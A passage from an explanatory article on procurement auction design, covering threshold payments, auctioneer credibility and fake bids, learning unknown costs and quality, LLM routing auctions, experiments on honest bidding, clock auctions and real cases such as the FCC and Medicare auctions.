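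A larger budget spreads the work more evenly but gives more of it to expensive suppliers. Garimidi and colleagues prove that the total cost of the work is at most (*B*/*c* + 3)/4 times the minimum, where *B* is the budget and *c* is the lowest supplier cost. When *c* is 1, this limit is 1.25 times the minimum for a budget of 2 and 3.25 times for a budget of 10.

### A dishonest buyer

A worker gains nothing from an extra bid that lowers the price, but the buyer saves money. If the buyer invents a sixth worker who bids 17 dollars, the payments to A, B and C drop from 18 to 17, and the bill falls from 54 dollars to 51. A buyer who reads the bids first can invent a bid of 16.01 and pay 48.03. No worker sees the other bids, so each will believe that a rival made this one.

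Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who charged a trusting elderly customer his full mail-in bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) points out that suspicion of such overcharging alone can keep bidders away or change their bids. Workers who expect the buyer to push the price down to their own bids will ask for more than their costs, as they would in a pay-as-bid auction.

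Akbarpour and Li call an auctioneer's deviation *safe* if, for each bidder, some set of rival bids would have produced the same experience under the rules. An auction is *credible* if no safe deviation is better for the auctioneer than following the rules. They study one-item auctions that earn the auctioneer the most on average, where only the winner pays and bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

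Among sealed-bid auctions of this kind, only pay-as-bid is credible. If a winner's payment for a given bid could depend on the other bids, the auctioneer would always claim the payment that was better for the auctioneer. In procurement, a pay-as-bid buyer can cheat only by hiring a more expensive worker or nobody, and neither saves money.

The other credible format is an open auction, in which honest behaviour is still dominant for the bidders. In the procurement version, the buyer phones each worker separately and keeps lowering the price until only as many workers remain as there are jobs. The buyer could then pretend that a rival was still in and lower the price further, but might lose a worker by doing so.

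Whether the buyer takes this risk depends on the cap. Suppose one job is worth 100 dollars to the buyer, and each of two workers has a reservation price that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 dollars. The buyer's best cap is 50 dollars, but the buyer has announced 80. When the price reaches 70, one worker drops out. Under the rules, the buyer hires the other at 70, for a profit of 30. If the buyer instead pretends that both are still in and keeps lowering the price to 50, the remaining worker accepts with probability 50/70, and the average profit is 35.71.

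With a cap of 50, the auction starts at 50 and the buyer is no longer tempted to push the price lower after a worker drops out. If one worker drops out at 40, hiring the other at 40 brings a profit of 60, and any lower price loses more through refusals than it saves. As with any cap, the buyer will sometimes hire nobody. Akbarpour and Li prove that a credible auction of this kind also exists when the possible teams form a matroid, for example when any three of five workers can do the job.

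No auction in the class they study can therefore combine sealed bids, a dominant strategy for the bidders and an auctioneer with no motive to cheat. A buyer who insists on sealed bids with threshold payments needs some outside check. The problem would disappear if all the bidders announced their bids publicly and simultaneously. Comparing bids afterwards also helps, since the five workers would discover that none of them had bid 17, but the buyer could still claim that a stranger had.

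*Identity-Compatible Auctions* (Zeng, 2025) examines this case, in which nobody knows how many real bidders there are. Zeng cites an estimate that about 9 percent of bidders in a sample of eBay Motors auctions were fake, and that 22 percent of listings contained fake bids.

Zeng shows that even pay-as-bid is vulnerable to fake names if the buyer or seller announces the number of bidders. In the earlier pay-as-bid example with four workers, a worker with a cost of 0.2 bids 0.40, but bids 0.30 if the buyer adds four invented names and announces eight bidders. Concealing the number solves this problem, and Zeng proves that a first-price auction that does so is essentially the only revenue-maximising auction that deters fake names on both sides and never makes an honest bidder lose money. If the number has to be public, a posted price is the best auction that removes the seller's incentive to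 add fake names.

Two later results weaken the case for pay-as-bid. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the optimal first-price auction stops being credible when the seller's own cost is private, while the open ascending auction can still work. In procurement, the equivalent case is a buyer who alone knows what the job is worth. The paper also covers secret side deals between the auctioneer and one bidder. The ascending auction withstands these deals, but the first-price auction may not, even with public announcements.

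*Very Credible Auction* (2026) raises a simpler objection. If A has a reservation price of 10 and bids 17, A should still accept if the buyer comes back and offers 12. The buyer can therefore cheat A without deceiving anybody about the other bids.

### Costs that the bidders have yet to learn

A worker who doesn't know what a job will cost can't bid that cost. For a single job, a worker who cares only about the average gain can bid the average of the possible costs, and the usual proof still holds. When jobs repeat, workers have a new reason to lie, because a worker who wins one job learns what the next will cost.

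Suppose a worker's cost is equally likely to be 3 or 7 dollars, doing one job would reveal which, and the price is 4.50 every time. The honest bid is 5, which loses. If the worker bids 4, they lose 50 cents on average on the first job. But half the time the cost turns out to be 3, and the worker gains 1.50 on every later job. With 100 more jobs to come, bidding 4 rather than 5 earns the worker about 75 dollars on average.

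The language-model companies on the platform designed by Rontogiannis and colleagues face this problem, because the cost of a query depends on the task and the length of the answer. The platform doesn't know how good their answers are either, so it scores each answer and drops a company when even an optimistic estimate based on its scores falls below the user's minimum.

Among the remaining companies, the platform subtracts an allowance from each bid and picks the lowest result. The allowance is larger for companies that have served fewer queries, so that newcomers get a chance. The winner's payment is

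the winner's allowance + the lowest (bid − allowance) among its rivals

up to a fixed maximum. For example, suppose one company bids 3 cents with an allowance of 1, and another bids 4 cents with an allowance of 0.5. The results are 2 and 3.5, so the first company wins and receives 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 cents. A bid of 4.5 would have tied, so this is its threshold.

The platform also sends some queries, regardless of bids, to companies that have served too few, and pays them the maximum. This lets the companies learn their costs at the user's expense, so they gain less from bidding low to get experience.

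Rontogiannis and colleagues call it a *robust equilibrium* when every company bids its current cost estimate, because that bid gives the best worst-case profit if the next query might be the last. In the example above, a worker who judged bids this way would not pay 50 cents to learn. Companies that expect many queries may reasonably judge bids differently, and if they know how many queries there will be, the equilibrium is only approximate.

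If the companies bid their estimates, with high probability all but a vanishing fraction of queries go to the cheapest company that meets the quality standard. The average payment approaches the second-lowest average cost among the qualified companies, which is what the platform would pay if everyone knew the costs and qualities from the start.

Rontogiannis and colleagues simulated 70,000 queries in each of two settings, using recorded answers from real models. In the final pass through the questions, the cheapest qualified company served at least 96 percent of queries in both settings.

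| | Graduate-level science questions | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated companies | 4 | 9 |
| Companies that met the quality standard | 2 | 3 |
| Payment compared with the winner's cost | 10% above | 71% above |
| Payment compared with the winner's listed price | 12% below | 37% above |

These payments leave out the queries that the platform assigned for learning. With those queries included, the user paid 10 percent less than the listed price for science and 51 percent more for mathematics. The results differ because in science the second-cheapest qualified company had costs only 18 percent above the cheapest, while in mathematics the gap was much larger.

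The simulation shows how much competition affects the price, but it doesn't test whether companies would bid honestly, because the simulated companies were programmed to do so. Rontogiannis and colleagues also invented the costs, by dividing listed prices by 1.25. Collusion is an obvious worry in a market with two qualified companies, as they acknowledge.

Repeated buying can also drive suppliers away. *Threshold Mechanisms for Dynamic Procurement with Abandonment* (Khodabakhsh, Nikolova and colleagues, 2023) studies sellers who close down if a round's payment doesn't cover their overheads, as some power plants do. Threshold payments can still keep them honest about those overheads. But a buyer who always picks the cheapest seller faces less competition later, so splitting the work to keep several sellers in business can cost less over time.

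### Quality the buyer cannot see

When quality is hidden, threshold payments still make honest bidding the best strategy, but hiring the lowest honest bidders may be a mistake because their quality may be lower. A worker's reservation price includes the value of other offers, and skilled workers usually have better ones. A supplier may also have low costs because it uses poor materials.

Suppose each worker's output is worth five times their reservation price to the buyer, who can't tell good work from bad until long afterwards. The work of A, B, C, D and E is then worth 50, 70, 80, 90 and 200 dollars. The threshold auction hires A, B and C, the three worst workers, for 54 dollars in total and gets work worth 200, for a profit of 146.

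The buyer can do better by refusing very low bids. With a minimum bid of 19 dollars, A, B, C and D all bid 19, a lottery picks three of them, and each winner receives 19. The buyer pays 57 dollars for work worth 217.50 on average, so its average profit is 160.50. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023) proposed an auction of this kind, the Lowball Lottery Auction, and showed when a price floor is optimal.

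Zhang's *Optimal Procurement Design* (2025) extends the idea to cases where quality is a concern only at some prices. Sellers may bid only within certain intervals, and the lowest bid wins. Sellers can compete on price within the intervals, where a lower price is worth the risk to quality, but not in the gaps between them, where it isn't. The winner usually receives the second-lowest bid, and Zhang shows that bidding this way is still a dominant strategy.

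When the allowed bids have gaps, the payment rule needs one correction. Suppose two sellers compete for one job, and bids must lie between 10 and 20 or between 30 and 40. A seller with a cost of 25 should bid 30. But if the rival also bids 30, this seller wins only half the time, for a gain of 5. If the auction paid the second-lowest bid, the seller could bid 20 and gain 5 for certain. The auction therefore pays less than the second-lowest bid in such cases. Here a payment of 25 would be enough, because the seller would then gain nothing by bidding 20.

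To choose the intervals, the buyer must know how quality varies with cost and how costs are distributed, which a plain threshold auction doesn't require. The buyer also turns away some good, cheap workers.

A buyer who purchases often can learn quality from experience, as Chen and colleagues assume. If the buyer learns only during a trial period that ignores the bids, honest bidding is exactly dominant, but the total loss from imperfect choices grows as *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds. If the buyer keeps learning and freezes only the estimates used for prices, the loss grows as *T*^(1/2), but a worker may gain up to about *T*^(−1/4) per round by lying, under an extra condition on how clearly the best producer leads. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, continued learning reduces the loss from 10,000 to 1,000, but the possible gain from lying is up to about 0.03 per round when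 costs are between 0 and 1.

If the buyer can judge the finished work, payment can depend on that judgment. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, let each supplier report a cost and the probability that the buyer will accept its answer. The supplier's score is the value of an acceptable answer times that probability, minus the cost. The supplier with the highest positive score wins. Its payment is the value of an acceptable answer if the buyer accepts its answer, or zero if not, minus the runner-up's score in either case.

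Suppose an acceptable answer is worth 100 cents. One supplier has a 90 percent chance of success and a cost of 30 cents, so its score is 60. A rival with a 70 percent chance and a cost of 20 cents scores 50. The first supplier wins. It receives 50 cents if the buyer accepts the answer and pays the buyer 50 cents if not. On average it receives 40 cents and gains 10 after its cost, which is the difference between the scores. A supplier that exaggerated its chances would raise its score but not its payment, and might win a job that loses it money. If the rival inflated its score to outbid the first supplier, it would lose 10 cents on average.

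The guarantee that suppliers report truthful scores assumes that they can bear losses on single jobs and care only about their average profit. It also assumes that learning the rivals' scores wouldn't change a supplier's belief about the buyer's verdict. In this example, if those scores could shift a supplier's estimate of its chances by 5 percentage points, the supplier could gain up to 5 cents by misreporting.

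The guarantee is weakest where it relies on the buyer's judgement. Suppliers aim for what the buyer will accept, which may differ from what is good, so a lenient judge can lead the buyer to pay for bad answers and lose money. The design is safe for the buyer if the judge is on average at least as strict as an accurate judge would be, or if the runner-up's score is high enough to cover the judge's errors.

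## Do bidders in experiments and real auctions bid honestly?

Honest bidding is the best strategy under threshold payments, but people may not notice this. Experimenters can test whether people notice, because they choose what the item or job is worth to each participant. If an experimenter promises to pay a participant who wins an item 16 dollars minus the price, the participant's honest bid is 16 dollars.

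Most of these tests use selling auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Overbidding in these auctions corresponds to underbidding in procurement, because a buyer who bids more than the item is worth and a worker who bids less than the job costs both risk winning at a loss.

### Second-price auctions in the laboratory

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, had students at the University of Houston bid for one item at a time against four or nine rivals. Each student's value for the item was a random amount between $0 and $28.30, and each started with $10 to cover losses. After every auction, the students saw all the bids and the bidders' values. The table counts a bid within 5 cents of the bidder's value as honest.

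| Auction | Bidders | Below value | Honest | Above value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 5 | 5.7% | 27.0% | 67.2% |
| Second-price | 10 | 9.6% | 32.5% | 57.9% |
| First-price | 5 | 92.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| First-price | 10 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0% |

The students clearly responded to the payment rule, since they bid below their values when they had to pay their own bids. In the second-price auctions, they typically bid about a dollar above their value, whether it was high or low. Some earlier experiments had found that bidders settle on honest bids, but those experiments didn't allow bids above value, which are the most common mistake.

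Kagel and Levin give two reasons why bidders keep bidding above their value. First, bidders don't naturally ask what they gain from the auctions they win only by overbidding. Second, they get little feedback that would correct them. With five bidders, a winner lost money about one time in four, and a given bidder lost money in only 5 percent of auctions. The rest of the time, bidding too high did no harm and may have seemed to help. Only 2 of 21 students bid exactly their value for at least the last five auctions of a session.

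The five workers would get equally weak feedback on their bidding mistakes. Suppose C, whose reservation price is 16 dollars, thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50 dollars. A bid that is *d* dollars too high or too low matters only if the threshold falls between the bid and 16 dollars. This has probability *d*/50, and C then loses *d*/2 dollars on average, so the mistake has an expected cost of *d*²/100 dollars. A bid of 15 or 17 costs C one cent on average, a bid of 11 or 21 costs 25 cents, and a bid of 6 or 26 costs a dollar.

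Advice leads more bidders to bid honestly, but many still don't. Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2022), in *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*, tested the Vickrey auction for several items. The share of participants who bid honestly was 20 percent without advice and 47 percent with advice about why honesty is safe. Some of the increase may come from participants obeying the experimenter, so the researchers ran similar experiments with pay-as-bid auctions, where honest bidding isn't the best strategy.

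Bidders also have some reason to distrust such advice. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) reports that when Google began to auction advertising, it made a genuine mistake in claiming that honest bidding was best in its auction. Google used the generalized second-price rule, under which an advertiser can gain by bidding less than a click is worth.

### A common price against pay-as-bid

Cason and Gangadharan (2005), in *A Laboratory Comparison of Uniform and Discriminative Price Auctions*, tested sellers instead of buyers. Participants played landholders who could reduce pollution at a cost that only they knew, and made sealed offers to a regulator with a fixed budget. In one treatment, the regulator paid every selected seller the same price per unit of environmental benefit, set by a rejected offer. In the other, it paid each selected seller their own offer.

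Most offers were within 2 percent of cost under the common price and at least 8 percent above cost under pay-as-bid. These sellers bid much more honestly than the Houston students, but pay-as-bid still performed better overall.

The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose the buyer has 63 dollars and all five workers bid 8 percent above their reservation prices. The four lowest bids are then 10.80, 15.12, 17.28 and 19.44 dollars, so a pay-as-bid buyer can hire A, B, C and D for 62.64 dollars. With threshold payments and honest bids, the buyer can hire only three workers on the same budget, at 18 dollars each, because a fourth would have to accept 63/4 = 15.75 dollars.

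The pay-as-bid buyer's advantage depends on small mark-ups. A could ask for 17 dollars instead of 10.80 and still get a job, and if the buyer returns every year, A has time to learn this. If A, B and C all ask for just under 18 dollars, the buyer again hires only three workers.

Some real auctions instead give sellers a reason to ask for less than their goods are worth to them. Cason, in *An Experimental Investigation of the Seller Incentives*, studied the yearly pollution permit auctions that US law required the Environmental Protection Agency to hold. In these auctions, the sellers who asked for the least received the highest bids. Suppose two sellers value their permits at 10 and 14 dollars, and two buyers bid 30 and 20. If both sellers are honest, the second receives 20 dollars. By asking for 9, that seller would receive 30. The other seller then has a reason to ask for even less, so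 the asking prices reveal little about what the permits are worth to the sellers.

### Bids on Mechanical Turk

Besides the repeated pie-chart auctions that paid workers their own bids, Singer and Mittal ran a Mechanical Turk auction with a truthful payment rule. The buyer spent part of the budget on early arrivals, calculated a price from their bids, and offered that price to later arrivals who had bid that much or less. A worker's own bid therefore did not affect that worker's price.

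In this auction, 391 workers each made one bid of up to 40 cents per assignment. The average bid was 16.33 cents. Singer and Mittal used the bids to simulate budgets from 50 to 1,000 dollars. Under their rule, the buyer got a little under half as many assignments as a buyer who knew every worker's cost could have bought. The price typically moved by only a cent or two after the first 16 to 32 bids.

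These simulations treat the bids as true costs, but the experiment couldn't check whether they were. The instructions told workers only that a mechanism would use their bids to allocate the work, so the workers couldn't know that honesty was best. In the other experiment, a control group of 66 workers did the same kind of assignment for a fixed 3 cents, plus 3 cents for taking part. This suggests some of the 391 bidders asked for much more than they needed, although people who accept 3 cents may be the ones who would have bid low anyway.

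The two experiments can't show how much a truthful payment rule improves honesty, because they differed in more than the payment. Workers bid once in the first and up to 15 times in the second, and nobody learned the rules in either. The experiments do show that rejection drives workers away. When Singer and Mittal rejected every bid, or compared bids with a random hidden price, almost nobody stayed beyond six rounds, even though each bid earned 3 cents. Bidding didn't harm the work. Workers who had bid misjudged the share of red by an average of 2.57 percentage points, compared with 2.59 for the control group.

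Singla and Krause (2013), in *Truthful Incentives in Crowdsourcing Tasks using Regret Minimization Mechanisms*, doubt that buyers should ask workers for their costs, because workers may not trust the buyer, understand the rule, or even know their own costs. Singla and Krause propose offering each arriving worker a price to accept or refuse, and learning from the answers.

Suppose the buyer has 600 dollars and expects 100 workers. If 40 percent would accept 10 dollars, 50 percent would accept 12, and 60 percent would accept 15, the buyer could hire 40, 50 and 40 workers at these prices. Only 40 workers would accept 10 dollars, while 60 would accept 15 but the budget covers only 40 of them. The buyer doesn't know these percentages, so the method estimates them from past answers, adds an allowance for prices it has rarely tried, and offers the price that looks best. In tests that included costs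 gathered on Mechanical Turk, Singla and Krause report a 180 percent improvement over the best earlier method.

### The descending clock

A buyer can also pay threshold prices without asking for sealed bids. In a *descending-clock auction*, the buyer lowers the price in small steps until only as many workers remain as there are jobs, and pays each of them the current price. Workers who leave can't come back.

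If the clock starts at 50 dollars and everyone leaves at their reservation price, E leaves at 40 and D leaves at 18. The clock stops there, and A, B and C receive 18 dollars each, as they would with sealed bids and threshold payments.

Li (2017) explains in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* why people might find a clock auction easier. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, wherever another strategy first departs from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of keeping to it.

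If C leaves when the clock is at 25 dollars, C gains nothing. If C stays and plans to leave at 16, the worst outcome is also to gain nothing, so leaving now can't be better. Once the price is below 16, C still gains nothing by leaving, and staying leads either to no job or to a job that loses money. C can see the right choice at every price without thinking about what the other four will do.

Sealed bids fail this test because a bid of 15 could win C a job at 40 dollars, a gain of 24, while an honest bid of 16 could lose and gain nothing. To see that 16 is still better, C has to compare the two bids at each possible threshold. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person who can't reason case by case would recognise it as dominant.

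Li shows that when each worker either gets a job or doesn't, every auction with obviously dominant strategies is essentially a *personal-clock auction*, in which each worker faces their own moving price. The buyer can therefore offer different workers different prices, for example because their work differs in value.

Workers also have a reason to bid honestly in the clock auction when they distrust the buyer. The buyer can invent a rival to keep the price falling, but C still does best by staying until the price reaches 16. Li proves more generally that a buyer who can make only promises that each worker can check individually can achieve exactly the results that auctions with obviously dominant strategies can achieve.

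### Testing the clock

Li tested the theory in 2015 with 144 students at Ohio State University, in groups of four. Each student's value for a prize was an amount between $10 and $110 that was the same for everyone in the group, plus a private amount between $0 and $20. Half the groups played ten rounds of a sealed second-price auction, and the other half played ten rounds of a rising-clock auction. The instructions didn't mention dominant strategies.

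All the groups then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar version, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount between 0 and 3 dollars and pay the second-highest bid plus that amount. Li included it because some students might have seen ordinary clock auctions before.

The table shows the average gap, in dollars, between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. If everyone had bid honestly, the gap would be zero.

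| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | 8.04 | 3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | 4.99 | 1.77 |
| Unfamiliar version | 1–5 | 3.99 | 1.83 |
| Unfamiliar version | 6–10 | 3.69 | 1.29 |

With honest bidding, the winner would have earned about 4 dollars on average. Even after five rounds of practice, the typical error in the sealed auction was larger than that. The clock auction cut the errors by more than half in every row but didn't eliminate them.

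The advantage also appeared outside auctions. In another part of the experiment, four students took turns to receive one of four money prizes. When they submitted ranked lists in advance, 36 percent of the games ended differently than they would have with honest lists, compared with 7 percent when each student picked from the prizes that were left. In 2017, Li repeated this part with 404 students who played only once, for prizes worth up to 15 dollars, and the figures were 40 and 8 percent. Students who ranked the prizes wrongly lost 2.30 dollars on average.

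### Is it the clock or the way bidders see it?

In Li's clock auction, unlike in a sealed-bid auction, bidders watch the price move, can act while it moves, and see how many rivals remain. Obvious dominance depends only on bidders being able to act as the price moves.

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) separated these features in an experiment, which Zhang (2026) reviews in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*. They added a "passive clock": participants submit sealed bids, then watch a clock run until their own bids take them out of the auction. Nobody can act while it runs, so the auction is still a sealed second-price auction and honest bidding is not obviously dominant.

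The passive clock alone removed about half of the difference in errors between the sealed auction and the full clock auction. Letting participants act live removed a further 12 percent, which wasn't statistically significant, and showing them when their rivals left removed almost 40 percent. This fits poorly with Li's explanation, because acting live is the one feature that makes honesty obviously dominant, and it had the smallest effect.

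Zhang suggests that a clock leads people to compare neighbouring bids. C can compare a bid of 20 dollars with one of 19. The results differ only if the threshold lies between them, and then bidding 19 wins C a job that pays at least 3 dollars more than C's cost of 16. By the same reasoning, 18 is better than 19, and so on down to 16. If C starts from 12, each comparison favours the higher bid, up to 16. Comparing 16 directly with 30 is harder because C has to consider many possible thresholds at once.

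Learning from results could explain the same data. In the Berlin experiment, participants who bid before watching a passive clock made much the same first bids as those in the ordinary sealed auction, and the groups' bids differed only in later rounds. If the clock mainly helps people understand past mistakes, it will help a worker who bids only once less. Li's single-round results suggest that acting in turn can still help one-time bidders, at least when they choose among prizes in front of them.

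A better explanation may not be enough without changing the format. Zhang reports a second-price auction with five bidders in which describing the price as set by the other bids, as the buyer could do for C, didn't change how people bid. That weakens the case for relying on such a description, although providing one costs the buyer almost nothing.

### Television stations and medical equipment

The US Federal Communications Commission ran a large descending-clock auction in 2016 and 2017 to buy broadcasting rights from television stations, so that it could sell the airwaves to mobile phone companies. Stations that refused the falling price kept broadcasting, but they had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with each other. Before lowering a station's price, the commission's software checked whether a channel was still available for it. If so, the station could accept the lower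 price or stay on the air. If not, the price froze and the commission bought the rights at that price.

The frozen price works like a threshold. A station that insisted on more would have left the auction earlier and kept its channel, and one willing to accept less would have received the same amount. Li notes that clock auctions of this type are obviously strategy-proof, so a company with one station only had to decide whether each offer was worth more than staying on the air. A company with several stations could still profit by withholding one.

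The commission paid about 10 billion dollars to 175 stations. Its first target, a larger block of airwaves, would have cost about 86 billion, and the mobile companies offered far less, so it reduced the target three times. This case shows that a buyer can run a clock auction even when the selection problem is too complicated for any bidder to follow, but we can't tell from it how many owners bid honestly, because only they knew what their stations were worth to them.

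Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, used a much worse rule when it began to auction contracts for equipment such as oxygen supplies and wheelchairs. It selected the lowest bidders and paid them all the median of the winning bids, so about half of them were paid less than they had asked for. Suppliers could also refuse the contract after seeing the price.

That right of refusal made bids almost meaningless. If C can walk away, C risks nothing by bidding 1 dollar and is guaranteed a place among the lowest bidders. But if all five workers bid 1 dollar, the price is 1 dollar and nobody accepts. Brian Merlob, Charles Plott and Yuanjun Zhang tested this combination in a laboratory and published the results in 2012. It failed to produce competitive prices or fill the buyer's needs. Paying the lowest rejected bid and holding bidders to their offers worked well.

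In the round that took effect in 2021, Medicare paid the highest winning bid instead of the median, which still gives bidders a reason to bid above their costs.

### Language models as bidders

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, gave five language models the same kinds of auctions. In second-price auctions with independent values, the average distance from the theoretical bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid, was about 5.6 percent for people, 8.7 for GPT-4o, 9.7 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 3.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.2 for GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In clock auctions, GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy outright instead of going through the price steps. The small model Llama-3-8B was off by 55 percent.

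Except for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the models that erred mostly bid too little, unlike people, who mostly bid too much. In procurement, models that err this way would bid above their costs and miss profitable jobs. Telling GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku to treat their bid as the price at which they would leave a clock auction made their bids more honest. All five models are older, but GPT-5-mini already bids so accurately that sealed threshold payments look well suited to software that reasons this well.

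### What the mistakes cost

The next table applies typical mistakes to the five workers under threshold payments, with three jobs.

| Bids | Hired | Buyer pays | Cost of the work | Workers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | A, B, C | 54 | 40 | 14 |
| Everyone bids 1 dollar too low | A, B, C | 51 | 40 | 11 |
| Only D bids too low, at 15 | A, B, D | 48 | 42 | 6 |
| Everyone bids 1 dollar too high | A, B, C | 57 | 40 | 17 |
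| Only C bids too high, at 19 | A, B, D | 57 | 42 | 15 |

If all workers make the same bidding mistake, money shifts between the buyer and the workers, but the cheapest workers still do the jobs. The work can cost more when one worker makes a mistake, because a job may go to someone who isn't the cheapest. The Houston students' habit of adding about a dollar is therefore less wasteful than it looks, as long as they all add about the same amount.

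If workers make that mistake in reverse, they bid too low and the buyer saves money at their expense. This saving may not last, because a worker who repeatedly loses money on jobs will leave, just as one student in the second-price sessions had to stop bidding after losing the whole starting balance.

Bidders also depart from the theory under pay-as-bid. In Kagel and Levin's first-price auctions with five bidders, 78 percent of bids were above the equilibrium bid for bidders who care only about their average gain. In procurement, the same behavior would mean workers ask for less than the theory predicts, which fits the good performance of pay-as-bid in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment.

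By Shah and colleagues' measure, bids differ from the theoretical bid by about 25 percent in first-price auctions and by less than 6 percent in second-price auctions. Part of the first-price gap may come from a sensible dislike of risk, and part may come from bidders making different guesses about their rivals, which can send the job to a worker who costs more.
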